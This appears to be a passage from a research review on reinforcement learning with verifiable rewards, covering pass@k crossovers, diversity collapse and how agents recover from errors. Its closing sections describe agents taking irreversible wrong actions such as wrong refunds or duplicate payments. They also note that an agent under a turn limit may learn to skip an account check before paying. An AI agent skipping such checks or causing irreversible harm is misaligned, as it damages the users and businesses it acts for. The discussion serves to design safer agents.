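*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) explains mathematically how this can happen. Suppose a model has two methods, one that solves 70 per cent of problems and another that solves only the remaining 30 per cent, and uses each half the time. A single attempt succeeds 50 per cent of the time. If training makes the model choose the first method 90 per cent of the time, that rises to 66 per cent. But success within eight attempts falls from 99.6 to about 87 per cent, because the model now often makes all eight attempts without using the second method. Liu proves that when each method is the only way to solve certain problems, such a shift must make at least one problem less likely to be solved. The untrained model is guaranteed to overtake the trained one, given enough attempts,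 only if the hardest problems also depend on methods with below-average success. Liu assumes that training can only shift probability between fixed methods, so the conclusion that it can't enable a model to solve new problems follows partly from that assumption.

Other replies question how general the effect is and what causes it. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) retested nine public models at ordinary response lengths. Only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and only narrowly, though many of the tests had little power to detect a small crossover. With responses of up to 32,000 tokens, two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their untrained versions, but two 7-billion-parameter models did not. Length limits can distort the comparison, much as turn limits do for agents. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one untrained model reached the limit in 30.6 per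 cent of responses and its trained version in 12.2 per cent, which hid a crossover that appeared at 32,000.

Yang traces the loss to the 2 or 3 per cent of problems on which the trained model settles on one wrong answer. Before training, the model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one 105 times and the other never. On average, though, training helped on hard problems.

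Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that models lose diversity because of the problems chosen for training. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it within 256, so more training on that problem can't improve success within 256 attempts but can make the model's solutions less varied. When they updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its success within 256 attempts rose above the starting model's on harder benchmarks. Plain GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so their version gives each failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average, which pushes the model away from its usual wrong answers. Ordinary training also made some previously unsolved problems solvable, but more problems went from solvable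 to unsolved.

"Unsolved" should be interpreted carefully in all these studies, because a problem the model solves once in a thousand attempts will go unsolved in 256 attempts about 77 per cent of the time. With enough attempts, a language model could in principle produce almost any answer, so the limit of what it can solve always depends on the number of attempts.

That dependence may explain much of the difference between single-turn and multi-turn results. Suppose an agent makes an error on 20 per cent of turns and repairs 30 per cent of its errors. Over 50 turns, it finishes with no unrepaired errors in about one of every 1,900 attempts, so 128 attempts have only about a 7 per cent chance of including a success. If training raises the share of repaired errors to 70 per cent without changing the error rate, 128 attempts almost always include one. The task then appears to have gone from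 impossible to solvable, although the agent could already repair errors and now does so more reliably.

Zhu and colleagues offer evidence of this kind from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The untrained model assigned the trained model's actions only slightly lower probability than its own, but whole successful attempts were far more probable under the trained model. The second result is weaker evidence than it appears, because any model that has changed at all will, on average, assign its own attempts a higher probability than its predecessor does. It shows that small changes add up over many turns, but not that the untrained model had no other way to succeed.

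The earlier agent study is less conclusive than its title suggests. Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions that need two linked searches. Given 64 attempts of up to five turns each, the model solved 81 of 100 questions, compared with 77 before training. It solved five new questions and failed one it had solved before, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22 per cent of the time. With a single attempt it did slightly worse than before, at 33.5 per cent against 36.3, although the reward was based on single-attempt success. It also tried a wider range of searches, so the gain may come more from variety than from skill. Fine-tuning on worked examples of the same training problems lowered the number solved within 64 attempts to 73. The researchers attribute the improvement from reinforcement learning to reweighting strategies the model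 already had.

### Actions the agent cannot take back

Better recovery helps little if the first mistake is permanent. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested 12 models on 129 errors that agents had made in customer-service, tool-use and app tasks, with each model continuing from the point just after the error. The best model fully recovered 16 per cent of the time without help, and 27 per cent when told what had gone wrong and how to repair it. For 15 of the errors, the environment's code rules out any repair. Where the researchers could establish exactly when an error became permanent, it was at the wrong action itself, so no later turn could fix it.

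Many of these errors also produce no warning. An agent that switches on roaming for the wrong phone line gets a message saying that the change succeeded. In DeepCoder-MT, by contrast, the agent can see from failed tests that something is wrong, so the recovery skills it learns there may not carry over to errors without a warning. Task success also doesn't guarantee that the agent has corrected its errors. Dokme and colleagues found the original error still in place in 40 of 84 successful app attempts. These errors included duplicate payments.

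For an agent that sends money or deletes records, success within eight attempts is the wrong measure, because every attempt can do damage. An agent with a 5 per cent chance of sending a wrong refund on each attempt has about a 34 per cent chance of sending at least one wrong refund over eight attempts. The designer should measure success on a single attempt and, as in the matched-state comparison, how well the agent chooses just before the irreversible action.

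A final reward can still teach caution if it treats such errors as permanent. A simulated bank could give zero to any attempt that sends a wrong payment, even if the agent later recovers the money, as Mehta and colleagues do for breaking existing features. BudgetMix doesn't provide this protection. Under a turn limit, checking the account number uses a turn, just as sending the payment does, so an agent with few turns left may learn to skip the check.
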